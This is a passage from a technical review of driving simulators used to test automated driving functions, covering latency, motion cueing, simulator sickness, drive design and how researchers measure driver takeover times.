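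Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Berlin connected a real cyclist to an automated shuttle bus in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*. The bus stood on a test bench and followed an avatar of the cyclist, which its camera filmed on a screen. The cyclist rode a stationary bicycle nearby. The researchers ran three manoeuvres twice on the bench and twice on a proving ground, at a cycling speed of about 4.5 km/h. The bus took similar paths in both places when the cyclist rode at similar speeds. The researchers compared the paths by eye and give no error figures. One of the courses was too short on the bench because the scenario was misconfigured.

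### A car on an empty track

When a real car drives on an empty track among virtual traffic, the test needs no vehicle dynamics model because the car physically accelerates. Drechsler and colleagues used an electric Smart Fortwo for their Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop system. The CARLA simulator and the driving function ran on a computer outside the car, which received the car's position over a wireless network. The computer sent back pedal and steering commands, which actuators in the car carried out. The driving function received an object list, so this test also left out real sensors.

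The system took 225 milliseconds on average from the brake command to the first deceleration, compared with 16 milliseconds in pure simulation. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.1 m in 225 milliseconds. The wireless connection accounted for only about 5 milliseconds, and most of the delay came from the actuators, the positioning sensors and the car itself. Some of this delay comes from the test equipment, because a production car does not need an actuator to press its pedal.

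In the same 12 repetitions, the Smart drove at up to 40 km/h towards a stationary virtual car. The standard deviation of its final position was 16 cm, compared with 1 cm in simulation. The tests with the real car also revealed a fault that had not appeared in simulation. The car braked harder than the function had requested, so the calculated time to collision increased and the function released the brakes. The car then sped up slightly, and the function had to brake again.

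Drechsler and colleagues then compared the system with pure simulation in four scenarios at 20 to 50 km/h. The car's motion generally differed more from the simulation at higher speeds. In one scenario, a virtual child ran out from behind parked cars. The real car strayed slightly sideways, and the function classified the parked cars as obstacles and braked too early, mostly at 40 and 50 km/h. The researchers left a comparison with real targets on a track to future work, so these results don't show how well the system matches an ordinary track test.

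Other projects do compare their tests with real driving. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes AD-VILS, a vehicle-in-the-loop platform whose developers check its results against real-road tests. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real driving, but it uses an indoor small-scale vehicle whose motion is a poor guide to that of a full-size car.

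### Latency from input to picture and steering torque

Latency is the delay between a driver's input and the moment the driver sees or feels its effect. The update rates give a rough budget. The following one uses the rates at Kempten and assumes that each stage takes one full interval and that the computers draw a new image for every refresh:

| Stage | To the picture | To the steering torque |
|---|---|---|
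| Reading the steering angle | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Waiting for the next model step | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Calculating the car's motion | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Sending the result | 1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Drawing the image | 4.2 ms | – |
| Waiting for the next refresh | 4.2 ms | – |
| Total | 11.5 ms | 2.2 ms |

These totals leave out delays inside the devices, such as image processing in the projectors. The steering rig's 30 Hz limit would add about 5 milliseconds if the rig behaves like a simple first-order system. Updating the picture less often adds much more delay. Dong and colleagues' virtual world updates 50 times a second, so drawing and waiting would take 20 milliseconds each, bringing the total to about 43 milliseconds if the other stages are unchanged.

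Moving platforms have their own latency, usually 10 to 30 milliseconds in mid-size simulators (Melzi and Previati, 2024, *Driving simulator*). The Cologne platform lagged by up to 27 milliseconds. Its builders expected some lag from inertia and friction, but suspect that an overloaded computer also contributed, because earlier tests with simpler software had shown less lag.

Measured delays can be far longer than the time between software updates. Kaiser and colleagues filmed the bicycle and the picture for the bus's camera at 240 frames a second. The virtual handlebars lagged the real ones by an average of 225 milliseconds, although the software updated 90 times a second. Changes in pedalling power took more than 1.3 seconds to appear, apparently because of delays in the commercial bicycle trainer.

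A delay matters more at higher speeds. With a latency of 50 milliseconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 1.39 m before the driver sees the effect of a steering movement. With 225 milliseconds, it would travel 6.25 m, compared with 28 cm at the Berlin cyclist's 4.5 km/h.

A 50-millisecond delay matters more during quick steering corrections, when the driver reacts to an outdated picture, than on a straight road, where the car is merely 1.39 m further along the lane than the picture shows. If the driver steers left and right once every four seconds, the picture lags by 4.5° of the 360° cycle. At one cycle per second, the lag is 18°, which makes overcorrection more likely.

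### How delay changes driving

Melzi and Previati tested how much extra delay in a simulator's motion people notice. At Politecnico di Milano, 28 people, 26 of them non-professional drivers, steered a simulator through a slalom while cruise control held the speed at 40 km/h. The platform normally moved 30 milliseconds after the driver's input. In some runs, the researchers delayed the platform further but left the picture and steering torque unchanged. Drivers said whether a run included the extra delay, and at least four correct answers out of five counted as noticing it.

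About 20% of drivers could detect an extra delay of less than 40 milliseconds, and the estimated median detection threshold was 68 or 77 milliseconds, depending on the statistical distribution used. The most sensitive driver detected 12 milliseconds. A driver who was guessing would pass a round of five about 19% of the time, so the individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern. Melzi and Previati are most concerned about delays as long as the car's own response times, because even a trained test driver would struggle to tell whether the car or the simulator was slow.

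A driver can notice a delay without driving worse because of it. In an experiment by Blissing and colleagues, which *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) summarises, people drove real cars through a slalom while wearing headsets that showed them delayed video of the road. They adapted their driving to compensate for longer delays. This is a problem for simulator tests because drivers can complete the task while steering differently than they would on the road. The runs were too short to show whether the delay would cause sickness.

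Drivers have more trouble with a varying delay than with a constant one. In *Mitigating the Effects of Time Lag on Driving Performance* (2024), variation in the lag significantly reduced performance in a simulated driving task. Missed deadlines and busy networks cause such variation, so latency must be consistent as well as low on average.

Simulators can partly compensate for display lag by predicting the car's motion and drawing the picture slightly ahead of time. In the 2024 experiment, a predictive display significantly improved driving with both fixed and variable lag. The Dutch research organisation TNO earlier tested a compensation algorithm in its driving simulator, and *Compensation for delay in the visual display of a driving simulator* reports that it offset the display delay. But a prediction based on the car's current motion is least accurate when the driver suddenly changes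 direction, as in an emergency takeover.

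## How the driver is made to see and feel the car's motion

Even a simulator with no delay reproduces only part of what a driver senses in a moving car. In a car, the eyes, ears, hands and inner ear all respond to the same motion, but a simulator has to produce each sensation with separate devices. Engineers choose which sensations to include and how strong to make them.

### What the driver senses

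Drivers judge speed mainly by eye. As a car moves forward, objects ahead seem to stream outwards from the middle of the view, faster at higher speed. *Are Head-mounted Displays Really Not Suitable for Driving Simulation* (Himmels, Andreev and colleagues, 2023) describes this optic flow as the main basis for judging speed. Engine and wind noise add to the impression of speed. The inner ear contributes nothing at constant speed, because it responds only to rotation, acceleration and gravity.

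In a bend, the driver sees the road curve and the car's heading change. A real car also turns the driver's body, pushes it sideways and makes the steering heavier. At 90 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 m, the sideways acceleration is 1.25 m/s². A fixed simulator shows the bend but can't push the driver sideways, so steering torque is the main physical cue to how much force the tyres are producing.

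The width of the picture matters because people sense their own movement mainly through peripheral vision. Himmels and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that drivers need a view about 120° wide to judge speed correctly. The headset they tested covers 115°. A flat 43-inch screen viewed from 70 cm, an example from IPG Automotive's article on driving simulators, covers only about 68°. At Kempten, the 250° picture fills a curved screen 8.8 m in diameter and 4 m high. IPG Automotive recommends filling the scene with detailed objects, since an empty landscape gives the driver little to judge speed by.

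A headset can add depth by showing each eye a slightly different picture, but the angle between the eyes helps people judge distance only within about 2 to 3 m. To judge the distance to a car 50 m ahead, drivers rely on its apparent size, which objects it hides, and how quickly it seems to move compared with objects further away, all of which an ordinary screen shows.

### Why a platform cannot copy the car

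Suppose the simulated car pulls away at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds. It travels ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 m and reaches 6 m/s. A platform that copied this movement would need 6 m of travel, and another 6 m to stop at the same rate.

Most platforms have far less room. The Delft University of Technology simulator used in *Autoscaling* (Jain, Lazcano and colleagues, 2025) can move only 0.5 m from its centre. Speed is another limit. The Cologne platform in *Development of a 6-DoF Driving Simulator with an Open-Source Architecture* can accelerate at up to 7 m/s², but its top speed forwards and backwards is 0.68 m/s, which it would reach after 0.23 seconds at 3 m/s².

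TU Dresden has built a simulator that drives on wheels. It weighs about 5.2 tonnes, reaches 45 km/h and needs an area of 70 × 70 m for full motion quality. It could accelerate at 3 m/s² for about 4 seconds, which is less time than a car spends accelerating when it joins a motorway. It would cover 26 m in that time and then need another 26 m to brake at the same rate.

### Classical washout

Motion cueing turns the simulated car's accelerations into movements the platform can make. The oldest motion-cueing method, classical washout, reproduces the start of each acceleration and then lets it fade. The software first scales the acceleration down. A high-pass filter then lets quick changes through and removes sustained acceleration. Finally, the platform returns slowly to the centre to make room for the next movement, ideally too gently for the driver to notice.

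The Kempten simulator uses classical washout. Its platform has limited travel but moves in all six degrees of freedom: forwards, sideways and vertically, and in roll, pitch and yaw. According to AB Dynamics' *Vehicle Dynamics Simulator*, this type of platform responds to frequencies of up to 60 Hz and carries up to 500 kg. AB Dynamics (2018) reports a latency of as little as 4 milliseconds in roll.

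For sideways motion, Wei and colleagues give a gain of 0.75 and a cut-off frequency of 0.1 Hz. They do not state the order of the filter. With a simple first-order filter, a constant sideways acceleration would produce the fraction

0.75·e^(−2π·0.1·t)

of that acceleration after t seconds. The table compares this with the sideways settings of another washout method in *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025), which has a first-order filter, a gain of 0.4 and a cut-off of 0.5 Hz:

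| Time after onset | Kempten settings | Gain 0.4, cut-off 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 75% | 40% |
| 0.5 s | 55% | 8% |
| 1 s | 40% | 2% |
| 2 s | 21% | under 0.1% |

The Kempten settings use high scaling compared with the usual range of 0.2 to 0.6 given by Jain and colleagues. They suit a lane keeping test because the simulator would reproduce a steering correction that goes back and forth once every 2 seconds at about 74% of its real strength. But Wei and colleagues suggest that the settings may explain why sideways jerks felt weaker to drivers in the simulator than in the car.

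The first-order calculation is optimistic because all the platform's acceleration is in one direction, so the platform would never stop moving. To stop and return to the centre, it has to push the driver the opposite way, which is a false cue, a motion that the simulated car did not make. With three identical 0.1 Hz filters in series, which do return the platform to the centre, the push would reverse after about 0.9 seconds.

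### Tilt coordination

Gravity can replace some of the missing push. If the platform slowly tilts backwards while the picture still shows a level road, part of the driver's weight presses into the backrest. The inner ear cannot distinguish this from forward acceleration. To imitate an acceleration a, the platform must tilt by an angle θ for which

sin θ = a/g

where g is 9.81 m/s². An acceleration of 1 m/s² needs a tilt of 5.9°, and 3 m/s² needs 17.8°.

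The platform has to tilt slowly enough that the driver doesn't notice the rotation. Jain and colleagues use a threshold of 3° per second, as do the Cologne researchers. At that rate, the platform needs about 2 seconds to imitate 1 m/s² and almost 6 seconds to imitate 3 m/s².

Travel therefore suits quick movements and tilt suits sustained ones, but neither works well for movements in between. The Cologne platform can reproduce quick jolts of up to 7 m/s² and, at its maximum tilt of 20°, a steady 3.36 m/s². If the car speeds up and slows down about once every 7 seconds, however, the platform's published limits allow only about 0.6 m/s² by travel and 0.5 m/s² by tilt. Adaptive cruise control in stop-and-go traffic can easily accelerate or brake harder than that.

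### Predictive control

A fixed filter uses the same settings for every manoeuvre, so engineers have to tune it for the most violent one. Adaptive washout adjusts its settings during the drive. A model predictive controller calculates how the platform would move over the next few moments under different commands, and selects those that best reproduce the car's motion without exceeding the platform's limits. It carries out only the first command, then repeats the calculation, many times a second.

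This works best if the controller has a forecast of the car's motion, but nobody knows what a live driver will do next. *Real-Time Forecasting of Driver-Vehicle Dynamics on 3D Roads* (2021) notes that existing controllers are therefore designed as if the present motion will continue. While an automated driving function is driving, its planned path could provide a better forecast. That forecast becomes useless when the person takes over, and engineers often want to study that moment.

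Computing time is another obstacle. *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* looked 3 seconds ahead in a recorded drive, where the future was already known, and the calculation took about twice as long as the drive itself. *A nonlinear real time capable motion cueing algorithm* (2025) instead uses deep reinforcement learning to produce a method that runs in real time.

A controller that looks ahead can also create false cues. If hard braking is coming, it may start tilting the platform early because it cannot tilt it fast enough later. The driver, still cruising, feels a movement for no apparent reason. In an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues, 7 of 38 participants reported such movements.

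Jain and colleagues give the tilt only as much of the acceleration as it can deliver in time. At 3° per second, tilting can increase the imitated acceleration by about 0.51 m/s² each second. If the car's braking builds up at 2 m/s² each second, the tilt supplies 26% of it, and the platform's travel supplies as much of the rest as it can. They report that this improved immersion, but only eight students and employees took part.

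Their pilot tests revealed a more basic problem for research on automated driving. The researchers had wanted participants to use a tablet during the automated drive, but the motion no longer felt like driving when participants saw only the car's interior. They therefore showed participants the road and told them to watch it. At level 3, however, a driver is allowed to look at a tablet, and the view of the road then cannot compensate for the motion platform's shortcomings.

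### Fixed and moving simulators

Motion changes how people drive, though not always by much. *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Driver Performance* describes an early experiment in which 24 drivers in four groups drove with different amounts of motion, from none to a combination of roll, yaw and reduced sideways movement. Drivers with motion steered less and kept closer to their path. The researchers also varied the cornering stiffness of the tyres, and its effects remained visible even with fewer motion cues. A fixed simulator may therefore be enough for comparing two versions of a car.

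*A comparison of fixed-base and moving-base driving simulators*, from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, also concludes that fixed-base simulators are valid for most driving tasks, although drivers in the fixed simulator kept noticeably further to the right in their lane. Lane keeping is a likely exception, because a driver who keeps further to the right will trigger a lane departure function on that side sooner, even if the function and the car model are perfect.

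Motion may matter more in takeover tests. In *Feel the Movement* (2018), people in a moving simulator received takeover requests while busy with another task. Their responses depended on the road context, and urgent signals produced fast responses only under certain conditions. The paper notes that most such tests use fixed simulators, although motion is an important source of information for someone who is not watching the road. A fixed simulator could therefore make an urgent signal look more reliable than it is.

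Adding motion does not always make a simulator seem more realistic. The U.S. Department of Transportation compared several simulators with the motion switched on and off, and found that its effect on perceived realism was relatively small and sometimes negative. Drivers felt best able to brake with the motion on in one simulator and with it off in another.

The strength of the motion also affects how valid comfort ratings are. In *Can We Study Autonomous Driving Comfort in Moving-Base Driving Simulators* (Bellem, Klüver and colleagues, 2017), more than 70 people rated the comfort of automated driving, either on a test track or in a simulator with one of two motion settings. Only one setting gave valid results, and the findings supported using weaker motion than the real car's. Raising the scaling to 1 (full strength) for realism could therefore make comfort ratings less accurate.

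Spending on displays and controls may help more than spending on motion. Dony, Ziraldo and Govers (2026) had the same people drive with simpler and more realistic versions of all three. More realistic displays and controls changed how people controlled the car, while more realistic motion increased the effort they reported. The researchers suggest that force-feedback controls may be a critical investment. Their study did not include a real car for comparison, so it cannot show which version brought driving closer to normal.

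More realism does not always give better data. IPG Automotive advises matching the detail to the purpose. It recommends a good motion platform for ride and handling tests, and authentic controls and mirrors for testing displays and switches. This advice is sensible, although the company sells simulators for all these purposes.

### Headsets and screens

Himmels and colleagues compared a headset with a 310° LED wall, with motion switched off in both simulators. The 31 people who finished the study drove in both. In one task, they had to stay 50 m behind a car travelling at 92 km/h, without a speedometer. The results were about four times as likely if the display made no difference as if it did. Presence, the feeling of being inside the simulated world, was also similar. People stopped slightly less accurately at a marked line with the headset, but the evidence for this was weak and the two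 simulators had different brake sensors.

In *Driving simulation* (2024), 32 people with a headset and 43 with three monitors likewise reported similar presence and realism. However, the headset users had to get closer to a road sign to read it, probably because of the headset's lower resolution. This would matter in a test that depends on spotting missing lane markings or a small warning symbol. Participants also felt more present when they drove than when they sat in the passenger seat, so people may feel less present when the automated function is driving.

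Headsets seem less suitable than fixed displays inside a real car. *Projection Displays Induce Less Simulator Sickness than Head-Mounted Displays* (2019) describes two experiments in a car that moved on a test track while showing a virtual environment. Fixed displays caused less sickness than headsets.

### What causes simulator sickness

Simulator sickness is a form of motion sickness, with symptoms such as dizziness, headache, sweating and nausea. According to the leading theory, it is caused by a conflict between the motion people sense and the motion they expect from experience. In a fixed simulator, for example, the driver sees the car take a sharp bend, but the inner ear detects no turn.

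Some of this sickness is realistic, because city driving also makes people sick in real cars. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* (de Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022) distinguishes it from sickness caused by missing or false cues. A study of passenger comfort should reproduce the realistic kind and avoid sickness caused by missing or false cues.

In *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness*, Kolff, Himmels and colleagues (2025) took 52 people through the same recorded city drive 12 times in BMW's largest simulator, introducing different motion errors to test which were worst. False cues caused the most sickness, followed by missing motion and then by motion that was too weak. Errors in acceleration and braking were worse than sideways errors, and errors in yaw mattered least. Because a large platform can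 also make false cues larger, they argue that avoiding false cues may matter more than reproducing the correct motion perfectly.

De Winkel and colleagues combined 148 test conditions from 41 studies, converting all sickness scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Headsets averaged 0.131, compared with 0.064 for monitors and 0.070 for projectors. Many of the headsets were older models, which may explain why Himmels and colleagues found no difference when they used a newer one. Fixed simulators averaged 0.096 and moving ones 0.077, a difference that could be due to chance. Sharper, wider and smoother pictures seemed to reduce sickness in moving simulators but not in fixed ones. That pattern lost statistical significance when the researchers gave larger studies more weight.

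### How researchers score sickness

Most studies use the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, in which people rate 16 symptoms from 0 to 3. Researchers sum the ratings within each of three groups (nausea, eye problems and disorientation), add the three sums and multiply by 3.74. A driver with sums of 4, 5 and 3 would score 44.9 out of a possible 235.6.

Each group also has its own weight, which is used when its score is reported separately. De Winkel and colleagues found several papers that had added the weighted group scores and then multiplied the sum by 3.74. This mistake would give the same driver a score of 441, far above the maximum.

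Other scales use a single number, which people can give during the drive. Kolff and colleagues had participants turn a knob continuously to show how sick they felt, which let the researchers link increases in sickness to particular manoeuvres. The scales are not interchangeable. Someone halfway up the single-number Fast Motion Sickness scale would score about 22% of the maximum on the questionnaire, according to de Winkel and colleagues' conversion.

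### Dropouts and the people who remain

Dropout rates vary widely. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* gives an average of 15.6% across 46 headset experiments, not all of them about driving. Himmels and colleagues lost 16 of 53 participants to sickness, nine with the headset and seven with the LED wall. *Confident but incomplete*, a study of behaviour at T-junctions, lost 13 of 45 participants in a fixed simulator. In *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance*, sickness prevented 22 of 44 middle-aged and older adults with chronic pain from completing the first drive.

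*Driving simulation* lost only three of its 91 participants to sickness, but this low rate may be misleading because the researchers had already excluded people who reported being very prone to sickness.

When participants drop out because of sickness, the makeup of the sample changes. In *Effects of decades of physical driving on body movement and motion sickness*, 70% of the women and 35% of the men became sick during virtual driving. If a study started with 100 of each and everyone who became sick left, 30 women and 65 men would remain, and the share of women would fall from 50% to 32%. The final sample in *Confident but incomplete* had 29 men and two women, although the paper's account of the dropouts does not show how much of that imbalance came from sickness.

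Dropouts can also make the worse of two functions look better. Suppose 40 people try a function that brakes abruptly. Thirty tolerate it and rate it 7 out of 10. The other ten would have rated it 3, but they feel sick and leave. The average rating is then 7 instead of 6, and a gentler function that everyone finishes and rates 6.5 appears less comfortable.

People who feel sick but keep driving may drive differently, for instance by steering more gently to avoid feeling worse. Shorter drives help limit sickness, and Jain and colleagues kept theirs to 110 seconds partly for this reason. City driving caused the most sickness in Himmels and colleagues' study, so engineers can leave it out if the function being tested works only on motorways. De Winkel and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people stopped, why, and how sick they were at the time. Engineers can also keep the data recorded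 before someone stopped, to check whether those who left had already driven differently from those who finished.

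## How drives are designed and what is recorded

A drive must be short and gentle enough not to make people sick, but it must still contain the situation that the engineers want to study. The engineers also have to decide what the driver knows beforehand, how often the situation recurs and exactly which intervals the computers measure. These choices affect the result. In published experiments, the average time that drivers need to take over from an automated driving function ranges from less than one second to almost 20 seconds.

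### Choosing and building a scenario

*Simulation-based Design of a Handover Function* (Schudi, Herrmann and Kemper, 2023) distinguishes planned from unplanned handovers. Planned handovers follow from the route, for instance when the car approaches its motorway exit. Unplanned handovers are caused by something the function could not predict, such as fog, faded lane markings or a driver unfastening the seat belt.

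The type of handover determines how much notice is realistic. In the thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson criticises earlier experiments that gave drivers only 0 to 12 seconds' notice of roadworks, merging lanes or missing markings. Navigation services already warn of many roadworks, so a function on a real road could often ask the driver to take over much sooner.

Patel and Jung start their search for misuse scenarios with what the function should do, who will use it and where. Engineers then list the ways drivers could misuse the function and rank them by severity and likelihood. ISO 21448 offers prompts for this search, including false recognition, where the driver perceives the situation wrongly, and misjudgement, where the driver chooses the wrong action.

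Patel and colleagues designed a scenario in which the automated car overtakes a slower one in clear weather, daylight and light traffic, so that the missing lane markings are the only difficulty. This makes it easier to trace a mistake to its cause, but a driver who copes in this scenario may still fail in heavy traffic.

Engineers can also take scenarios from real roads or from official test catalogues. IPG Automotive's *HERMES* describes how the research project of that name at Kempten recreated situations from detailed real-world measurements and from the 2026 test package of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme.

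Engineers next decide how the function will reach its limit. Schudi and colleagues describe three kinds of sensor model. An ideal model gives the function an error-free object list, a phenomenological model adds the errors typical of a camera or radar, and a physical model calculates the sensor's raw data. Engineers who want to find the function's limits need at least a phenomenological model. If they only want to see how people respond, they can script the failure so every driver receives the takeover request at the same moment.

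The vehicle model must also accept commands from both the driver and the automated driving function. A driver can normally override a lane keeping function by steering hard enough for long enough. A scenario that switches control only when the driver presses a button leaves out this way of taking over.

Before inviting participants, engineers can run the scenario with CarMaker's driver model and vary its reaction time. They can check, for instance, whether a driver who reacts slowly would still have room to steer back into the lane.

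### Practice, order and repetition

People need time to get used to the pedals, the picture and the function. Without practice, their first takeovers partly reflect how quickly they learn the simulator. Krems and Keinath, with colleagues at BMW, had 52 people switch repeatedly between manual driving and automation at levels 2 and 3, and used questionnaires and eye tracking to follow how their understanding of the automation developed. But practice can also remove the mistake that engineers are looking for. To find out whether new owners will misunderstand a function, engineers should let people practise driving the simulator without explaining the function's limits.

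In Eriksson's first experiment, 26 people drove a fixed-base simulator built from a Jaguar XJ. Each person drove manually, with automation while watching the road, and with automation while reading a magazine. Eriksson varied the order of the drives between participants, because if everyone had read during the last drive, practice could have hidden some of the delay caused by reading. He also mirrored the route between the two automated drives, which kept the bends equally difficult but made them harder to recognise.

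The simulator prompted drivers to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds, about 24 times per drive, which produced about 12 takeovers. But people who have to put down a magazine every minute or so will soon expect the next request, so they may respond faster than someone who has been reading undisturbed for an hour.

One takeover request can also affect how drivers respond to the next. In an earlier experiment by Payre and colleagues, discussed in the thesis, drivers received two requests with 30 seconds' notice and, between them, an emergency request with only 2 seconds' notice. They took 8.7 seconds on average to respond to the first 30-second request and 6.8 seconds to the second. The thesis suggests that the emergency made the later request seem more urgent, although practice would also shorten the response time.

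The instructions given to drivers also affect what their response times measure. Eriksson told drivers to resume control only when they felt safe doing so, which shows how long people choose to take. Other researchers measure how fast people can respond by telling them to react as quickly as possible.

### What researchers record

The simulation supplies the vehicle's speed, position in the lane, steering angle, pedal positions and distance to other vehicles. Researchers use these signals to calculate measures such as time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and identifies 38 such measures and other indicators of how well a takeover went.

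A takeover can score well on one measure and still be bad. For example, some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of quality, but a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and, in dense traffic, dangerous for the car behind. Engineers therefore need to look at the deceleration too.

An eye tracker adds where the driver looked, for how long, and how soon after the request the driver first looked at the road. Sensors on the body measure heart rate or sweating. After the drive, participants rate workload, comfort or trust. Liang and colleagues compare the main ways of measuring the driver's side of a takeover:

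| Measure | When it is available | Disturbance to the driver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as steering | After each action | Low | Shows the driver's thinking only indirectly |
| Physiology | Continuously | High | Noisy and hard to interpret |
| Ratings | After the drive | Low | Depend on memory and self-assessment |
| Performance in a second task | After each task | High | Adds workload of its own |

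Physiological measures can be ambiguous. Researchers use heart rate, for example, to measure both drowsiness and workload. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure. Eriksson's results support this, because engineers who looked only at the overall workload rating could easily have underestimated the effect of reading. Reading delayed the takeover by about 1.5 seconds, but the overall rating rose only from 5 to 6.2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the separate ratings, only time pressure rose clearly, from 3 to 8.5.

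The HERMES project combined eye tracking with questions about how safe and comfortable people felt and whether they accepted the function. It ran from February 2022 to July 2025, according to Hochschule Kempten's *HERMES*. Drivers took part in Kempten's CarMaker simulator. The project also inserted virtual objects from CarMaker into the camera image of a real test car, which recognised the objects and braked for them. IPG Automotive describes these methods but gives no measurements.

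General Motors uses similar recordings to prepare a function that will let drivers look away from the road. It plans to introduce the function in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to pickups and other SUVs (Compton, 2026, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*). *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes the simulator tests in Michigan, in which hundreds of volunteers have sat in real GM cars surrounded by a 360-degree virtual environment. Staff in a control room monitor the volunteers' gaze, heart rate and stress, and measure how many seconds they need to take full control. To distract the volunteers, GM asks them to play the mobile game Candy Crush, because people who want a high score become absorbed in it.

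After the drive, General Motors asks participants whether they understood and trusted the function. It also wants to know whether they avoid intervening when the function is handling the situation. This is useful because a driver who takes over needlessly may create a risk that the function would have avoided. Researchers who record only responses to takeover requests would miss needless takeovers.

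### When a takeover counts as complete

ISO 21959, a standard for human factors in automated driving, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers end the interval at the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the steering wheel or a press of a button, while others end it at the first deliberate control input. Liang and colleagues use the first deliberate control input, and give the usual thresholds as a steering-wheel angle of more than 2° or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%.

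In an invented example, a driver touches the wheel 1.2 seconds after the request, presses the button at 1.6 seconds and turns the wheel by 2° at 2.4 seconds. Any of these times could reasonably count as the takeover time. Under Patel and Jung's limit of 1.77 seconds, the driver would pass if the touch or the button press is used, but fail if the 2° turn is used.

The choice of when to stop timing a takeover can also hide differences between scenarios. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between takeover scenarios, possibly because reaching for the controls is largely a reflex. Researchers who measure only up to that point may conclude that a difficult situation causes no delay, even though drivers need longer to decide what to do.

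The function's own steering can trigger a steering threshold. If the example car with K = 0.0025 s²/m has the Leaf's steering ratio, it needs about 8° of steering-wheel angle to follow a bend of 500 m radius at 90 km/h. A threshold of 2° from straight ahead would therefore record a takeover before the driver had done anything. Researchers must instead measure how far the driver turns the wheel from the angle the function is holding.

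If the clock starts when the software sends the takeover request, the measured takeover time also includes any delay in displaying the request. In the Southampton simulator that Eriksson used, the request appeared on a digital instrument panel, which at first lagged badly because the computer redrew each complete gauge whenever a value changed. Eriksson fixed this before the experiment.

### How widely takeover times vary

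Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies it covered, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Some of the variation comes from the situation. In one experiment that the review summarises, younger drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.18 seconds in light traffic. In another experiment, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds after a purely visual request and 1.88 seconds when a vibration accompanied it. The evidence on age is mixed. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61 seconds, but the traffic-density experiment found no significant effect of age.

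Drivers also generally take over more slowly when the time budget, the time between the takeover request and the moment when the car reaches the function's limit, is longer. In a study by Wu and colleagues, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends on the test as well as the driver, and engineers should not apply a measured value to a scenario with a different time budget.

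Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In Eriksson's experiment, drivers under no time pressure took a median of 4.57 seconds to take over when watching the road and 6.06 seconds when reading, but the slowest takeovers took 25.75 and 20.99 seconds. A function that allowed only the median time would stop driving too early for half of the takeovers.

Researchers often use a time budget of 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues found recommendations between 5 and 15 seconds. They calculated that, in the ten studies with usable figures, the recommended time budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of 6 seconds, while the takeover itself took 2.65 seconds. Without the one study that recommends 15 seconds, the average margin would be 5.3 seconds. Drivers need this margin because pressing a pedal or turning the wheel only begins the manoeuvre.

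A time budget can be too long, because drivers may see no reason for a very early takeover request and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the function predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. They caution that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

### Patel and Jung's misuse test

Patel and Jung used a fixed-base simulator with a Logitech G29 steering wheel for their CarMaker test with missing lane markings. The takeover request always came 7.96 seconds into the run, and the driver took over by pressing a button on the wheel.

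If the driver did not respond, the function was supposed to keep the car in its lane and stop it safely at the side of the road. The computer recorded when the driver pressed the button, how far the driver then turned the wheel, and whether and when the car left its lane.

Patel and Jung ran 50 test cases. They classify 22 as controllable and say that the other 28 ended in a lane departure. They publish the details of five cases, shown here with all times counted from the takeover request:

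| Case | Takeover | Steering input | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 s | 12.5° | None |
| 2 | 2.77 s | 3.2° | None |
| 3 | 3.12 s | 15.2° | 3.14 s |
| 4 | 1.16 s | 32.2° | 2.44 s |
| 5 | 3.39 s | 10.5° | 3.14 s |

Only the driver in case 4 took over within the limit of 1.77 seconds, but that driver made the largest steering input of the five, and the car then left its lane. In cases 1 and 2, the driver took over late but kept the car in its lane. Because a quick takeover is not always a good one, it makes sense to record steering as well as takeover time.

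In case 5, the car left its lane a quarter of a second before the driver took over, so the driver's steering cannot have caused the departure. According to Patel and Jung's specification, the function should have kept driving safely until the takeover. The test counts the departure as a hazard caused by misuse, but it was at least partly a failure of the function or of the way the scenario simulated it. Patel and Jung also give the interval between the departure and the takeover as 0.46 seconds, although the times they report differ by 0.25 seconds.

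### Errors in the probabilities

Patel and Jung use conditional probabilities to find out which mistakes lead to lane departures. The probability of A among cases in which B happened is:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

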